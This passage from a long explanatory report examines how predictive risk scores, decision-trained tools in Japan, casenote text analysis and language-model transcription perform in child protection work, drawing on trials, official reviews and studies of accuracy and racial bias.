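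Even these modest results are uncertain. After the tool's launch, morning teams screened in 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent. The estimated effect is in the opposite direction, so it depends heavily on which referrals the analysis compares. The two sessions also received somewhat different referrals. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the launch, but Haim and Vaithianathan write in their discussion of limitations that unreliable timestamps made this design impossible. They also write that the effects faded, but give no estimates for separate periods. If they are right, the effects shrank while teams were consulting the score more often. Workers may have learned to predict the score or to ignore it.

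The Northampton County trial lasted 14 months and found the opposite pattern to Colorado's. Supervisors there acted on high scores. Baron and colleagues found little change for lower-risk children and no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. The extra placements may explain part of the fall in new reports, since neighbours can't report concerns about a child who no longer lives nearby.

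| | Colorado trial | Western county | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How access varied** | At random, by household | By time of day | At random |
| **Who saw the score** | Teams, before deliberating | Teams, during morning meetings | Supervisors, with the case records |
| **Change in decisions** | Same number of investigations, different children | Slightly fewer low-risk investigations | More services and placements at highest risk |
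| **Change for children** | Fewer hospital visits linked to harm | Unclear | Fewer new reports |

The contrast between Colorado and the western county may be due in large part to what the researchers measured. Haim and Vaithianathan looked mainly at how often teams investigated children at each level of risk. The Colorado trial found no effect on that measure either, and its benefits appeared only in the hospital records. The western county's score may have had similar benefits that nobody has looked for. Linking the county's referrals to hospital data would help show whether there were any.

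Workers' understanding of the tool could also matter. In Colorado, supervisors interviewed at the end of the trial correctly remembered that the score summarized only a family's history, while many of Douglas County's workers were mistaken about what went into their score. Grimon and Mills suggest that when a model's inputs are deliberately narrow, workers remember that they have to judge everything else themselves. None of these trials varied the inputs or the training, so this is still a conjecture, as is the idea that a score helps more before deliberation than after it.

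The researchers examined some other explanations. In Colorado, larger teams seemed to gain a little more from the score, but the difference in children's health could easily be due to chance, and team size was not randomized. The benefit was about the same for children who entered in each of the first three quarters of the trial, which suggests that it did not fade quickly. Children who entered in the last quarter showed no benefit, but they had little time to appear in the hospital data.

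Haim and Vaithianathan tested how the display of the score affected decisions. Their county's screen coloured each score from green to red, so two referrals with almost the same predicted risk could appear in different colours. Teams were more likely to investigate a referral just above the line between orange and red than one just below it, and more likely to choose the formal track. At the lowest line, between "very low" and "low" risk, teams were unexpectedly less likely to investigate a referral just above the line than one just below it. The other two lines made no clear difference.

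## Japan: tools trained on past child protection cases

The American models predict whether a child will later be removed from home. Developers in Japan instead trained a tool on child protection staff's decisions in earlier cases, and a second tool probably worked the same way. Both dealt with temporary custody, in which a child guidance centre (the local child protection agency) separates a child from the family on its own authority, normally for up to two months. Newspapers reported both tools as failures of AI. In *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment*, a review from Osaka University, Kishimoto and Kudo (2025) compared the coverage with official documents and found much of it misleading.

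### How often staff took similar children into custody

Mie Prefecture, in central Japan, began with a paper checklist. After two babies died of abuse in 2012, its child guidance centres developed a risk assessment form, which they have used formally since 2014. *Introducing an AI-based child abuse support system in Mie*, a set of slides from the prefecture's child guidance centre, lists some of the 15 items that should make staff consider custody, including bruises above the neck or on the abdomen. According to the slides, it is acceptable to take a child into custody who turns out not to need it, but not to leave a child at home because nobody was certain and have the child die.

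Researchers at a national institute analysed about 6,000 of Mie's cases from 2013 to 2018 and built AiCAN, a tablet app that all the prefecture's centres began using in July 2020. The app compares a worker's answers on the form with earlier cases and shows, among other things, how often staff took similar children into custody. A figure of 39 percent means that staff took 39 of every 100 similar children into custody. It does not measure how many of the other 61 later came to harm.

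### The girl who died in Tsu

In May 2023 a four-year-old girl died in the city of Tsu, and police arrested her mother. The Japan Times reported that Mie Prefecture had decided against taking the girl into custody "based on" an AI assessment. The timeline published by the prefecture's review committee on child abuse deaths (2024) contradicts that account.

Staff made the decision in February 2022, more than a year before the girl died. Her nursery reported bruises on both cheeks and both ears the day before her third birthday, and the girl said her mother had hurt her. Staff went to the home and spoke to the mother first. They stayed at the front door, so they never saw the bed and toy box said to have caused the injuries. They thought the bruises were too slight to establish abuse and that the mother was willing to accept guidance, so they left the girl at home and arranged to monitor her.

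The app's figure of 39 percent appeared the next day. Login records contain no evidence that the caseworker or any manager looked at the app's result on the day they decided. Results usually took until the following day because of how the prefecture ran the system, although the supplier says the software can display them immediately. The head of the centre later said the figure had felt about right.

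The review committee found failings from the girl's birth onwards. Agencies had not properly assessed the mother's ability to cope, and in 2021 the centre returned the girl to her from an infant home without a handover meeting with the city and the nursery. After the nursery's report in 2022, staff ticked "no" on the risk form for dangers they had not checked. The committee also thought the mother's manner had misled staff. She had hidden her pregnancy and left the eight-day-old girl at a hospital's baby hatch, and staff who knew this history were reassured to meet someone so different from the person they had imagined. Meeting the mother seems to have made their judgement worse in this case, though defenders of workers' judgement often point out that workers, unlike a model, meet the family.

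The unchecked answers may well have made the app's figure of 39 percent too low, because marking a danger as absent makes the app compare the girl with children for whom it really was absent. Takaoka, in a research report on AI and risk assessment in child abuse cases, trained a model to reproduce custody decisions in Mie and found that staff had taken custody in only 14 percent of the cases. If the app's cases were similar, even 39 percent was nearly three times the average. Anyone who read it as "probably safe" was comparing it with 50 percent rather than with that average. The bruises on her face were also, by themselves, a reason on the paper form to consider custody.

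Nobody updated the figure before the girl died. She stopped attending nursery in July 2022. By December the centre knew about her long absence and a missed health check, but no one from the centre went to see her. She had hardly gained weight during her first year at the nursery, which the committee called an important sign of neglect that the agencies had failed to recognise.

The committee concluded that staff had hardly used the AI, and recommended making better use of it. Mie Prefecture still plans to improve its risk assessments with the system. A high figure on the day might have led staff to reconsider, as a score of 16 did for one team in Douglas County. But the tool's figures are based on past decisions, including bad ones. If Mie adds the girl's form from February 2022 to the database, it will count as another case without custody and slightly lower the percentage for the next child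 with bruised ears.

### The national tool and its 100 test cases

The national government wanted a similar tool for every centre. In the health ministry's *On the use of AI in child abuse cases* (2022), officials said they had interviewed local governments, including Mie. They listed the gap between the AI's judgement and veteran staff's sense of a case as a problem to solve. The Children and Families Agency later took over the project. The project cost about 1 billion yen over several years, including design, prototypes and evaluation.

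Staff would record which of 91 items applied to a child, such as an injury or a certain attitude in the parents. The tool, trained on about 5,000 abuse records, would return scores from 0 to 100, including a "temporary custody score" and a "recurrence score". In the 2024 fiscal year, centres run by ten local governments tried it on 100 past cases. Senior staff at each centre then said whether the custody score seemed right. They thought it too high in 13 cases and too low in 41. In another eight, the tool gave a range of scores too wide to be useful.

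The press reported those 62 cases as an error rate. Sakamaki (2025), in *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse amid high error rates*, wrote that the tool was incorrect in about 60 percent of cases. Unseen Japan's *Japan Cancels Billion-Yen AI Child Abuse Detection System After Failed Tests* reported that the tool had rated all 62 as low risk, which leaves out the 13 with scores that seemed too high and the eight with no usable score.

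The trial measured disagreement with managers, which is not the same as error. A manager who remembers how an old case ended may judge it more severely than anyone could have at the time. Two managers might also disagree about the same child. *Research on the use of AI in responding to child abuse* (2021), a survey by the company AiCAN for the health ministry, received responses from 162 of Japan's 220 centres. Nearly all of them used a risk assessment form when deciding on custody, but only about a tenth of those did anything to keep staff's ratings consistent. Interpreting the 62 would require knowing how often managers at different centres disagree about the same files.

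Some of the 41 low scores may also have been reasonable but misread by managers unfamiliar with the scale. Kishimoto and Kudo report that in the 2022 fiscal year Japan's centres handled 214,843 abuse cases and took children into custody over abuse 29,860 times, or about 14 times for every 100 cases. If the custody score was a well-calibrated probability, a typical child would score about 14. A manager who expected a mark out of 100 for seriousness would think 14 much too low, just as caseworkers in Douglas County took an 8 out of 20 for a neutral score.

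The agency decided to postpone the release. It judged that few centres would use the tool, that its scores were not accurate enough on their own, and that they might lead staff to make wrong decisions. It made this decision public at a meeting in December 2024, and the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* made it national news in March 2025. The agency now intends to train an AI tool on free text instead of a long list of items.

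### Why an account of severe violence scored 2 or 3

Unseen Japan, retelling the *Yomiuri* report, describes a child who said their mother had repeatedly slammed their head against the floor and beaten them "half to death". The custody score was 2 to 3 out of 100. An unfamiliar scale can't explain this result, because even an average case should score far higher.

The most likely reason is that the items were too coarse. According to an official quoted in coverage that Kishimoto and Kudo cite, staff could enter only whether an item applied, and the form had no place to record how severe an injury was or how much of the body it covered. Staff would presumably have entered a child's account of violence as "yes" on one or two items, and "no" on the items for visible injuries.

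Suppose 100 children in the training records have exactly those answers. Ninety-seven said a parent had once slapped them, and staff left them at home. Three described violence as severe as this child did, and staff took them into custody. The model cannot distinguish these two groups because their rows in the database are identical, so its best possible estimate for all 100 is 3 percent. That score is perfectly calibrated but useless for the child whose mother slammed their head on the floor.

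Experts also told reporters that 5,000 cases were too few. The 91 yes-or-no items allow 2⁹¹ possible sets of answers, more than 2,000 trillion trillion, so a model has to estimate most children's risk from others who only partly resemble them. Too little data could explain the eight cases with very wide ranges and some of the other doubtful scores, but it can't fully explain the score of 2 or 3. If the agency had collected 500,000 records in the same format, the example would contain 10,000 identical rows with 300 custodies among them, and the model would still estimate 3 percent, though with a narrower range.

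More items would help, and the same official said that important ones, such as a child losing weight, were missing. Outside experts considered adding items impractical because staff already had too much to fill in.

The target is harder to assess. The health ministry had given the custody rate as an example of what the tool would show, so the custody score was probably trained to predict past custody decisions. Imitating those decisions should have made the tool more likely to agree with senior staff, so their frequent disagreement with it suggests a problem with the inputs more than the target. But past decisions are also an inconsistent target. AiCAN found that much besides the risk assessment influenced whether a centre took custody. Centres often want to take a child but have no free bed, for example, and Mie's two shelters had only 35 places between them. A model trained on records from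 a centre with a full shelter will predict that moderately bruised children stay at home, even if staff wanted to move them.

### Learning from outcomes or from decisions

Anyone building such a model must choose what it learns to predict. Allegheny County chose an outcome, removal from home, which is only a proxy for harm. Mie's app reports decisions instead, so each tool leaves out some information that the other includes.

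A model trained on outcomes can show where staff were wrong. If children with a certain history keep coming to harm after staff leave them at home, the model will give such children higher scores. But it misses children who were in danger and never reached the recorded outcome, including those whom a visit made safe. Some outcomes are also missing from the data, such as what an investigation would have found in a family that screeners turned away.

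Every case has a decision to train on, and decisions can reflect aims that outcome data don't capture. For example, a screener may send someone to see a newborn whose parents use drugs, expecting to arrange treatment rather than remove the child. A model that imitates decisions can even improve on them, as Goldberg's formulas did with clinicians' diagnoses. But imitation only removes mistakes that vary from case to case. If most staff trust a mother who is polite at the door, the model will recommend leaving her child at home, as long as something in the record is correlated with politeness.

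In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues propose a model that learns from experts' decisions in cases where nearly all experts would decide the same way, and from outcomes in the rest.

Those cases are hard to find because usually only one worker decides each referral. The first step is to train a model to predict the decision *D* (1 for screening in, 0 for screening out) from the recorded facts *x*. If the model is well calibrated, screeners screened in about 97 percent of the referrals to which it assigns a 97 percent probability of screening in. The method then selects cases where the predicted probability is within a small margin δ of the decision actually made. With δ = 0.05, the model must have assigned that decision a probability of at least 95 percent.

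A confident prediction may still reflect one person's habits. If the same screener works every Saturday night and always screens in calls about drunken fights, the model will learn that rule from a single person. The method therefore estimates how much each prediction would change if the training gave slightly more weight to one screener's cases. It keeps a case if the influence is spread over many screeners and nearly all of it points the same way, or if no screener's extra weight would make a noticeable difference. Calling the set of cases that pass *A*, the final model learns from the label

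*Yᴬ* = *D* if the case is in *A*, and *Yᴬ* = *Y* otherwise,

where *Y* is the recorded outcome.

Suppose a county has had 200 referrals about newborns whose parents have a record of drug use. Different screeners screened in 194 of them, and 30 of those led to removal. A model trained on removal scores such referrals at 15 percent. The method replaces the outcome with "1" for all 194, which raises the score to 97 percent. Where screeners were about evenly split, the method keeps the outcome as the label. The girl in Tsu would have been in that group, because a custody rate of 39 percent means that staff were divided about children like her.

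De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on records from Allegheny County's hotline. They found referrals that screeners treated as high risk although the removal target did not fully reflect the danger. Training on the combined labels significantly improved precision for these cases, meaning that a larger share of the cases the model flagged were ones that should be flagged. This supports the county screeners' criticism of the score, that many children in danger never enter foster care, but it cannot show that the screeners were right about each family. The method assumes that agreement indicates correctness, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot be checked from the records alone.

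### When all the experts make the same mistake

The paper simulates what happens when that assumption fails, using real vital signs from emergency patients and 20 simulated staff deciding whom to treat first. The recorded outcome was admission to hospital, but the simulation also counted patients over 65 or in severe pain as needing priority. The table gives the AUC for true need, first for a model trained only on admissions, then for one trained on the combined labels.

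| Simulated staff | Admissions only | Combined labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate for most patients, guessing for the rest | 0.796 | 0.858 |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All turn away 80 percent of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| One sees 95 percent of the women and turns them all away | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| All turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The gain in the top row partly reflects the simulation's design, since the simulated staff knew about exactly the patients whom admissions missed. The three middle rows are more informative, and the method coped with strong bias in all of them. Where half the staff turned away every woman, or all of them turned away most of the women in need, decisions about women were not predictable enough for the method to copy. Where one person turned away nearly all the women, those decisions were predictable, but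 the method is designed to discard predictions that depend on one person. When everyone turned away every woman, the method treated their agreement as knowledge and did much worse than a model that did not use their decisions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking how much the combined labels change the rate at which each group is selected, and treating a large shift as a warning sign. In the simulation where the method failed, the gap in selection rates between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 in the other three biased simulations. A large shift does not prove that the combined labels are biased, because the outcome may have been the unfair label. Someone who knows the work has to decide which label is unfair.

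An agency can also have its model copy staff decisions where staff consistently act, but not where they consistently do nothing. The model then cannot learn a shared habit of overlooking a certain kind of danger, though it could still learn a shared habit of investigating some families too readily.

Neither version would have helped the child who scored 2 or 3. Both can detect expert agreement only through the recorded facts. In the example of the 100 identical rows, staff left 97 of the children at home, so the method would treat these as cases on which experts agree. That would be misleading for the three severe cases, which fall within the 5 percent of exceptions the method allows. Those cases differed in what the children had said, which the form had no place to record.

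## Casenotes: can written records supply the missing context?

The Japanese form had no field for recording how severe a beating was, but a worker's notes could have described it in a sentence. If fixed fields lose context, a model that reads workers' notes should recover some of it. Japan's Children and Families Agency is now counting on this. As early as 2020, researchers had criticised American developers for neglecting casenotes.

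In *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*, Field, Coston and colleagues (2023) obtained some 3.1 million notes that staff in one unnamed American county had written from about 2010 to November 2020. The average note had about 157 words and the average open case had 128 notes, or roughly 20,000 words. A worker who takes over such a case can hardly read all of it before her first visit.

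### Turning notes into numbers

The simplest method counts words. To stop common words from dominating, software usually gives more weight to rare ones:

weight = (times the word appears in the note) × log(*N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of notes and *n* the number that contain the word. Suppose "belt" appears three times in one note and in 1,000 of 100,000 notes overall. Its weight in that note is 3 × log(100), or about 13.8. "The" appears in every note, so its weight is zero. Counting ignores word order, so "mother hit father" and "father hit mother" look the same, and "no bruises" counts as a mention of bruises.

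A topic model groups words that tend to occur in the same documents into topics. One topic might include "court", "lawyer" and "hearing". The model then describes each family's notes as a mix of topics, such as 30 percent one and 10 percent another. This can reduce thousands of words to a couple of dozen numbers. Researchers read some of the notes to work out what each topic is about.

A language model can answer a question about a note, such as whether it mentions that the father has moved out. Developers can add the answers to a risk model as extra yes-or-no items, or show them to a worker. Language models handle word order and negation much better, but this method captures only what someone thought to ask about.

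### When the form and the notes disagree

Notes can help only if they contain something the form lacks. Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, looked for differences between the two in 2,000 cases from Washington State. Workers had rated each family on a risk matrix, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, and described the family in writing. An earlier research team had read these narratives and coded the risks as numbers. For physical abuse to the head, for example, the codes ran from 1 for no marks to 6 for permanent disability or death.

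Eleven items appeared in both records, but the records often differed on them. Where the narrative described an unsafe home, workers had marked "no risk" on the matrix in 31.5 percent of cases. The figure was 27.2 percent for economic hardship and 22.6 percent for a lack of basic resources, but only 3.7 percent for medical evidence of medical neglect. The largest mismatch concerned a child's inability to protect herself, which workers had rated as a moderate or higher risk on the matrix in 45.4 percent of cases where the narrative indicated no risk.

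Saxena and colleagues point out that these percentages do not show which record was right, because the same worker produced both. In their example, a worker rates a case as high risk on the matrix because sexual abuse took place, but writes in the notes that no danger remains because the child's main carer has acted to protect her. A model given only the matrix would miss the carer's action, which is the kind of context that notes are supposed to supply.

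However, the notes are not an independent check on the worker's impressions. Of the matrix items that best predicted the overall risk rating, the parent's "cooperation with agency" had the largest effect. Each extra point of concern about cooperation multiplied the odds of a higher overall rating by about 1.5. The cooperation score also correlated strongly with ratings of parenting skill, nurturance and protection of the child. A worker who finds a mother hostile may rate her poorly on all of these, and will probably describe her just as negatively in the notes.

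### Which children went home

In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues tested whether casenotes improve prediction. They studied 277 families who had left a family preservation programme in the American Midwest. More than 80 percent of the cases ended with the children reunited with their parents, and the researchers trained 14 classifiers to identify those that did not. The classifiers used different combinations of 19 topics from the notes and two questionnaires, one completed by parents about their attitudes to parenting and the other by caseworkers about how the family functioned.

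The most accurate classifier used only the parents' questionnaire. It was right for 86.4 percent of families, but mainly because it predicted reunion for almost all of them, and it identified only 16.7 percent of the families who were not reunited. The best classifier that used only topics was right for 70.2 percent of families and identified 35.7 percent of those not reunited. Combining topics with questionnaires did not help, and five of the six classifiers that did so identified none of the families who were not reunited.

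These percentages represent very few families. Working back from the published rates, the questionnaire classifier found one of six families and the topic classifier found five of 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Moon and colleagues note that a coin toss would have found half of them. But it would also have wrongly flagged 35 of the 70 reunited families in the test, whereas the topic classifier wrongly flagged 16. The topics therefore seem to have carried a little information, though not enough to be useful.

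This result is surprisingly poor, because the classifiers had each family's complete notes and did not have to forecast anything. A person who read the last few weeks of entries would often know how the case had ended. Much of the information was probably lost when Moon and colleagues reduced an average of 3,299 words per family to 19 proportions, and they acknowledge that this step hid much of the detail. For example, one topic was about arranging visits between parents and children, and a mother who came to every visit could have the same share of words about visits as a mother who missed them all.

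The questionnaires had a different weakness. Parents and caseworkers both had reason to give favourable answers, because the parents wanted their children back and the caseworkers' job was to help the parents succeed. Wisconsin's caseworkers similarly had reasons to adjust children's needs scores.

### The English trials

*Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger test that What Works for Children's Social Care, a British research centre, ran with four English councils. The team built 24 models to predict eight outcomes. One was whether a child whose case the council had closed would come back within 12 months and then need a child protection plan or a place in care. Some models used text from social workers' reports and assessments as well as the usual data.

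Before starting, the team decided that a model would succeed only if its average precision exceeded 0.65. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how many children the model flags, so average precision takes the whole ranking into account. An analyst goes down the list from the highest score, works out the precision at each child who had the outcome, and averages the results. If three children had the outcome and the model ranked them first, third and sixth, the average precision is

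(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72.

A random ranking scores roughly the base rate, which was between 2 and 7 percent for seven of the eight outcomes and up to 17 percent for the eighth.

None of the 24 models passed. According to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*, the models on average missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of their flags were wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 children will have the outcome. A model with those error rates flags 25 children, ten of them correctly, and misses 40. It classifies 94.5 percent of the children correctly, but a model that flagged nobody would classify 95 percent correctly. According to an earlier Community Care article, Somerset's council reported a "success rate of 95%" for an algorithm from the Behavioural Insights Team. Such a figure means little unless the council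 also reports what share of children had the outcome.

Ten of the models had an AUC above 0.65, but Clayton and colleagues dismiss this as an "easy win" because most children are not at risk and the models correctly classified most of those. Their objection is fair, although 0.65 was a very demanding threshold for average precision with outcomes this rare. In the Colorado trial, even a score of 20 meant only a 48 percent chance of removal, so that model would almost certainly have missed the English threshold for average precision. Yet children whose teams could see its scores seem to have come to less harm. The English models were far too inaccurate to be used to decide which cases a council should close, but nobody tested whether social workers would have made better decisions with them.

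Adding text improved some models and made others worse. Michael Sanders, who led the research centre, told Community Care that this surprised him, because his earlier work in a single borough had found a large benefit from text. He suggested that text goes out of date quickly as councils change their systems and ways of working and as staff leave. For example, a model may have learned that a phrase goes with high risk because one experienced team used it only for serious cases. If a new assessment template prints that phrase on every report, the phrase no longer helps to distinguish one child from another. More cases might have improved just over half of the models, but adding older data probably would not have helped.

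### Adding notes to a hotline model

Field and colleagues tested text on a much larger set of records. Hotline screeners in the county they studied already used a removal score like Allegheny County's. The researchers rebuilt the model with its original 818 predictors, then added weighted counts of 1,000 words, the 500 most strongly associated with removal and the 500 most strongly associated with staying at home. The model flagged the quarter of children with the highest scores.

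| | Records only | Records and notes |
|---|---|---|
| **AUC, all children** | 0.758 | 0.763 |
| **AUC, children with notes** | 0.698 | 0.719 |
| **Removals missed, children with notes** | 40.5% | 29.8% |
| **Wrongly flagged, children with notes who were not removed** | 31.8% | 40.3% |

Overall, the notes made almost no difference. For children who had notes, the new model missed fewer removals but wrongly flagged more of those who stayed at home. Merely having notes tended to raise a child's score. Among children with notes who stayed at home, the average score rose from 11.2 to 13.2. Since the model flagged a fixed number of children, it must have flagged fewer of those without notes and missed more removals among them.

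A family has notes only if the agency has dealt with it before, so using notes partly repeats the problem of past surveillance in Allegheny County. The words in the notes also seem to have helped a little, since the AUC rose among children who all had notes. But the notes came from the family's referrals and cases in the previous year, so the model still lacked the new caller's account, which Douglas County's teams spent more time on than the family's history. The test did not measure how much that account would have added.

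Field and colleagues were mainly looking for racial bias, and had reason to expect it. Words such as "belt", "whooped" and "shelter" were more common in notes about Black families, and "heroin", "anxiety" and "therapist" in notes about white families. Some of these differences reflect different events, but workers also quote the people they interview, so some may reflect how families speak. A model that counts words could therefore score two families differently because one mother said "whooped" and the other said "spanked".

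Adding text slightly narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children whom the model flagged, from 3.2 to 2.7 percentage points. Field and colleagues found little evidence that text made racial bias in risk prediction worse, and thought that the loss of privacy and transparency mattered more. But they also found that, among children with notes who were not removed, the model flagged Black children more often than white children by 2.7 points without text and by 6.2 points with it.

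### What workers leave out

Better language models could extract more from the same notes, but workers write them for particular readers. Moon and colleagues explain that notes give the court evidence, hold the caseworker and agency to account, and record what help the family received. Field and colleagues also found workers using notes to document and justify decisions. If a worker has decided to recommend removal, she has good reason to record every missed visit carefully. A model that predicts removal from her notes may be detecting her decision as much as any danger to the child, just as a Queensland checklist could reflect what its author had already decided.

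Workers also leave things out. In the files that Moon and colleagues read, some workers who drove a child to see a parent described the child's feelings on the way, while others recorded only the arrangements. During criminal investigations, workers noted that they had omitted details for legal reasons. Workers also omit much that a colleague would take for granted. A worker who writes that she has no safety concerns may have checked every room or only glanced into the kitchen. Her supervisor may know which is more likely, but a model has only the phrase. If software drafted the note, that would add another step between the visit and the record.

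Casenotes also present the family as the agency sees it. Field and colleagues point out that parents typically do not know what the notes contain and cannot contest them. Moon and colleagues cite police reports on the same case in which one officer described the home as in fair condition with food, and another described it as dirty with no food. If only the second report reaches the file, a model will treat the lack of food as a fact.

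*Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) uses notes from an agency in the Midwest to study how the child welfare system treats families. The researchers used a topic model in which they supplied a few words to start each topic, so that it could find themes that more common ones would otherwise hide. They concluded that the system itself creates risks for families, because caseworkers watch parents too closely and parents have little say in decisions. They also found that risks rise and fall over the life of a case, so no score taken at one moment can fully describe them. They warn against using casenotes to predict maltreatment, but consider them valuable for understanding how decisions are made.

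### Describing a case instead of predicting it

A description of a case can be accurate even when nobody can predict how the case will end. If a mother has started drug treatment, the notes probably include it, and a worker can check. But the notes cannot yet show whether the treatment will work or what the judge will decide, and both affect whether a court later removes her child. The weak results for prediction therefore do not rule out a tool that finds facts in a long file.

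Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tried this at a large Canadian child protection agency. The agency worried that it stayed involved with some families for too long, and wanted to use the notes to follow their progress. Most families have a service plan with specific activities, such as a father learning to control his anger. The researchers gave a language model one activity and one note at a time, told it to summarise the note, and asked whether the summary showed progress on the activity or work towards it. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on their own computers, so the families' notes did not have to be sent elsewhere.

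One researcher read all 6,031 notes from 100 cases and labelled them by hand, consulting two colleagues from the agency about the difficult ones. The comparison used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. For the shortest cases, the model and the researcher agreed on 80.4 percent of notes. They would have agreed on about 50.5 percent by chance, so κ = (0.804 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.60.

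| Length of case | Agreement | Kappa | Irrelevant notes labelled relevant | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.604 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.550 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.402 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.470 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The model did worse on the longer cases, which the agency most wanted to understand. Most of its mistakes involved finding relevant work where there was none. If an activity called for a "safety plan", the model tended to accept any note about safety. The researchers had removed people's names for privacy, so it also gave credit when the wrong parent did what the plan required. It missed some relevant notes because it did not recognise a hospital's initials or "Form 1", a term from mental health care.

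A stronger model or a list of local abbreviations would probably prevent some of these errors. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, and much more capable models were available by the time the study appeared. The agency could also leave the names in if it ran the tool itself.

Other difficulties came from the work itself. One plan said that the agency would engage two separated parents with a family mediator, but the parents were constantly at odds, and the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them over visits. Moon and colleagues could not easily decide whether this counted as work on the plan. A manager might say it did not, because mediation was not the caseworker's job. But caseworkers often do such things to build a relationship with a family, so it could also count. Because only one person labelled most of the notes, the study gives no figure for how often two social workers would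 agree, and so no upper limit on the agreement to expect from the model.

The plans also went out of date. In one example, a parent who was supposed to spend time with a child was placed under house arrest and could no longer visit. In the longest cases, the share of notes related to the plan fell during the second half, as workers dealt with new problems such as drug use or criminal charges. A tool that counted only progress on the plan would miss this work and make the workers look inactive.

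The researchers therefore also used the language model to label the themes each note mentioned, such as health, custody or conflict. In the longest cases, notes on several of these themes increasingly concerned matters outside the plan. A supervisor who saw that pattern could ask whether the family needed a new plan, without needing a prediction of how the case would end. The researchers only spot-checked the theme labels, so it is less certain that these are accurate than that the progress labels are. The practitioners on the team still saw more promise in this use than in risk scores.

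### Names the software misses

Field and colleagues found their clearest evidence of racial bias in tools that find facts in notes, which can seem harmless because they recommend nothing. The team tested four ready-made programs that pick out people's names from text. An agency might use one when a court has ordered a child's removal and a worker needs to find a relative who could take the child that night.

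The researchers took client names from county records that also appeared in the notes and checked how many each program found. All four programs found a smaller share of Black clients' names than of white clients' names. In notes on open cases, the widely used program spaCy recognised 61.5 percent of Black clients' first names and 72.8 percent of white clients'. The best program recognised 96.2 and 98.0 percent, so it still missed Black clients' names almost twice as often. The programs had particular trouble with unusual spellings and with names that are also ordinary words, such as Ruby or Precious.

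Field and colleagues also tested software that works out which words refer to the same person or problem, so that it can attach a mention of drug use to the right adult. They had only 200 hand-labelled notes for this test, too few to show whether the software treated Black and white families differently. The software was too inaccurate to use without training on the county's own notes.

Newer language models may recognise names better, and an agency could check this against its own client records before relying on the models. A worker can easily dismiss a wrong name on the list, but if the software has missed an aunt who would have taken the child, she cannot tell from the list that she should keep looking.

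## Language models: tools that write the record and give an opinion

The software in the Canadian and American studies analysed notes that caseworkers had already written. Social workers now also use language models to write the notes, and researchers have used a language model to forecast what will happen to a child. Unlike a form with fixed items, a language model can process the whole account of a case.

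A language model can also list what a worker's account leaves out. *MedSWFlow* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that turns a hospital social worker's referral into a draft case plan, using whichever language model the user connects to it. The program sorts the referral under five headings, such as family context and available resources, and marks anything missing or unclear instead of having the model fill the gap. Mao and colleagues added this structure partly because a model given free text may overemphasise whatever stands out. The headings bring back some of the structure of a form, although the worker no longer has to fill in every box.

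A language model can also suggest what to ask a child in an interview. For *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (2025), researchers showed 78 children aged six to eight a video of behaviour that could look abusive in another context. ChatGPT supplied the questions for 40 of the children, and untrained people questioned the other 38. ChatGPT used fewer questions, but they drew out about as much correct information and less false information overall. The human interviewers followed up more on what the children told them. A researcher still had to put ChatGPT's questions to each child, and in a real case that person would also have to notice if the child went quiet.

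### From a recorded visit to a case note

The most common use is transcription. According to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 85 local authorities were using AI transcription tools in social care. In a February 2026 CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, a large rural area of Scotland, explained how his staff use a tool called Magic Notes.

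On a home visit, the worker explains Magic Notes, asks whether the family minds, and records the conversation on a phone. The software transcribes the recording. The worker then chooses a template, such as a case note or a supervision record, and a language model uses it to draft a document. The worker edits the draft and copies it into the council's records system, because Magic Notes cannot write to it directly. The supplier deletes the transcript within 90 days, and after that nobody can check the record against what people said.

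The template has a large effect on what the tool includes. Morgan often uses one for general meetings, which keeps remarks about the weather and the football, while the one for formal supervision leaves them out. His council gave the supplier 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good case notes as the basis for the council's own template. He thinks a council that asks for a generic case note is more likely to get stigmatising language.

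Morgan compares the tool to a Dictaphone and a typist. The comparison fits the transcript well but not the draft, because a typist doesn't choose which parts of a conversation to keep. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* summarises a 2026 article arguing that similar tools in medicine select and reformulate what happened, so they act more like another clinician in the room than a stenographer.

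### Hours saved and sentences nobody said

Dumfries and Galloway adopted the tool because its children's social workers were working nine unpaid hours a week and spending a third of their time on administration. According to staff reports and the council's own data, the tool saved up to nine hours a week in a pilot with the adult protection team. Morgan, who championed the tool, admits to being close to a "pure enthusiast". About 300 of the 1,100 staff he had trained were using it regularly. The council planned to repeat its study of staff time once the tool had been in full use for a year.

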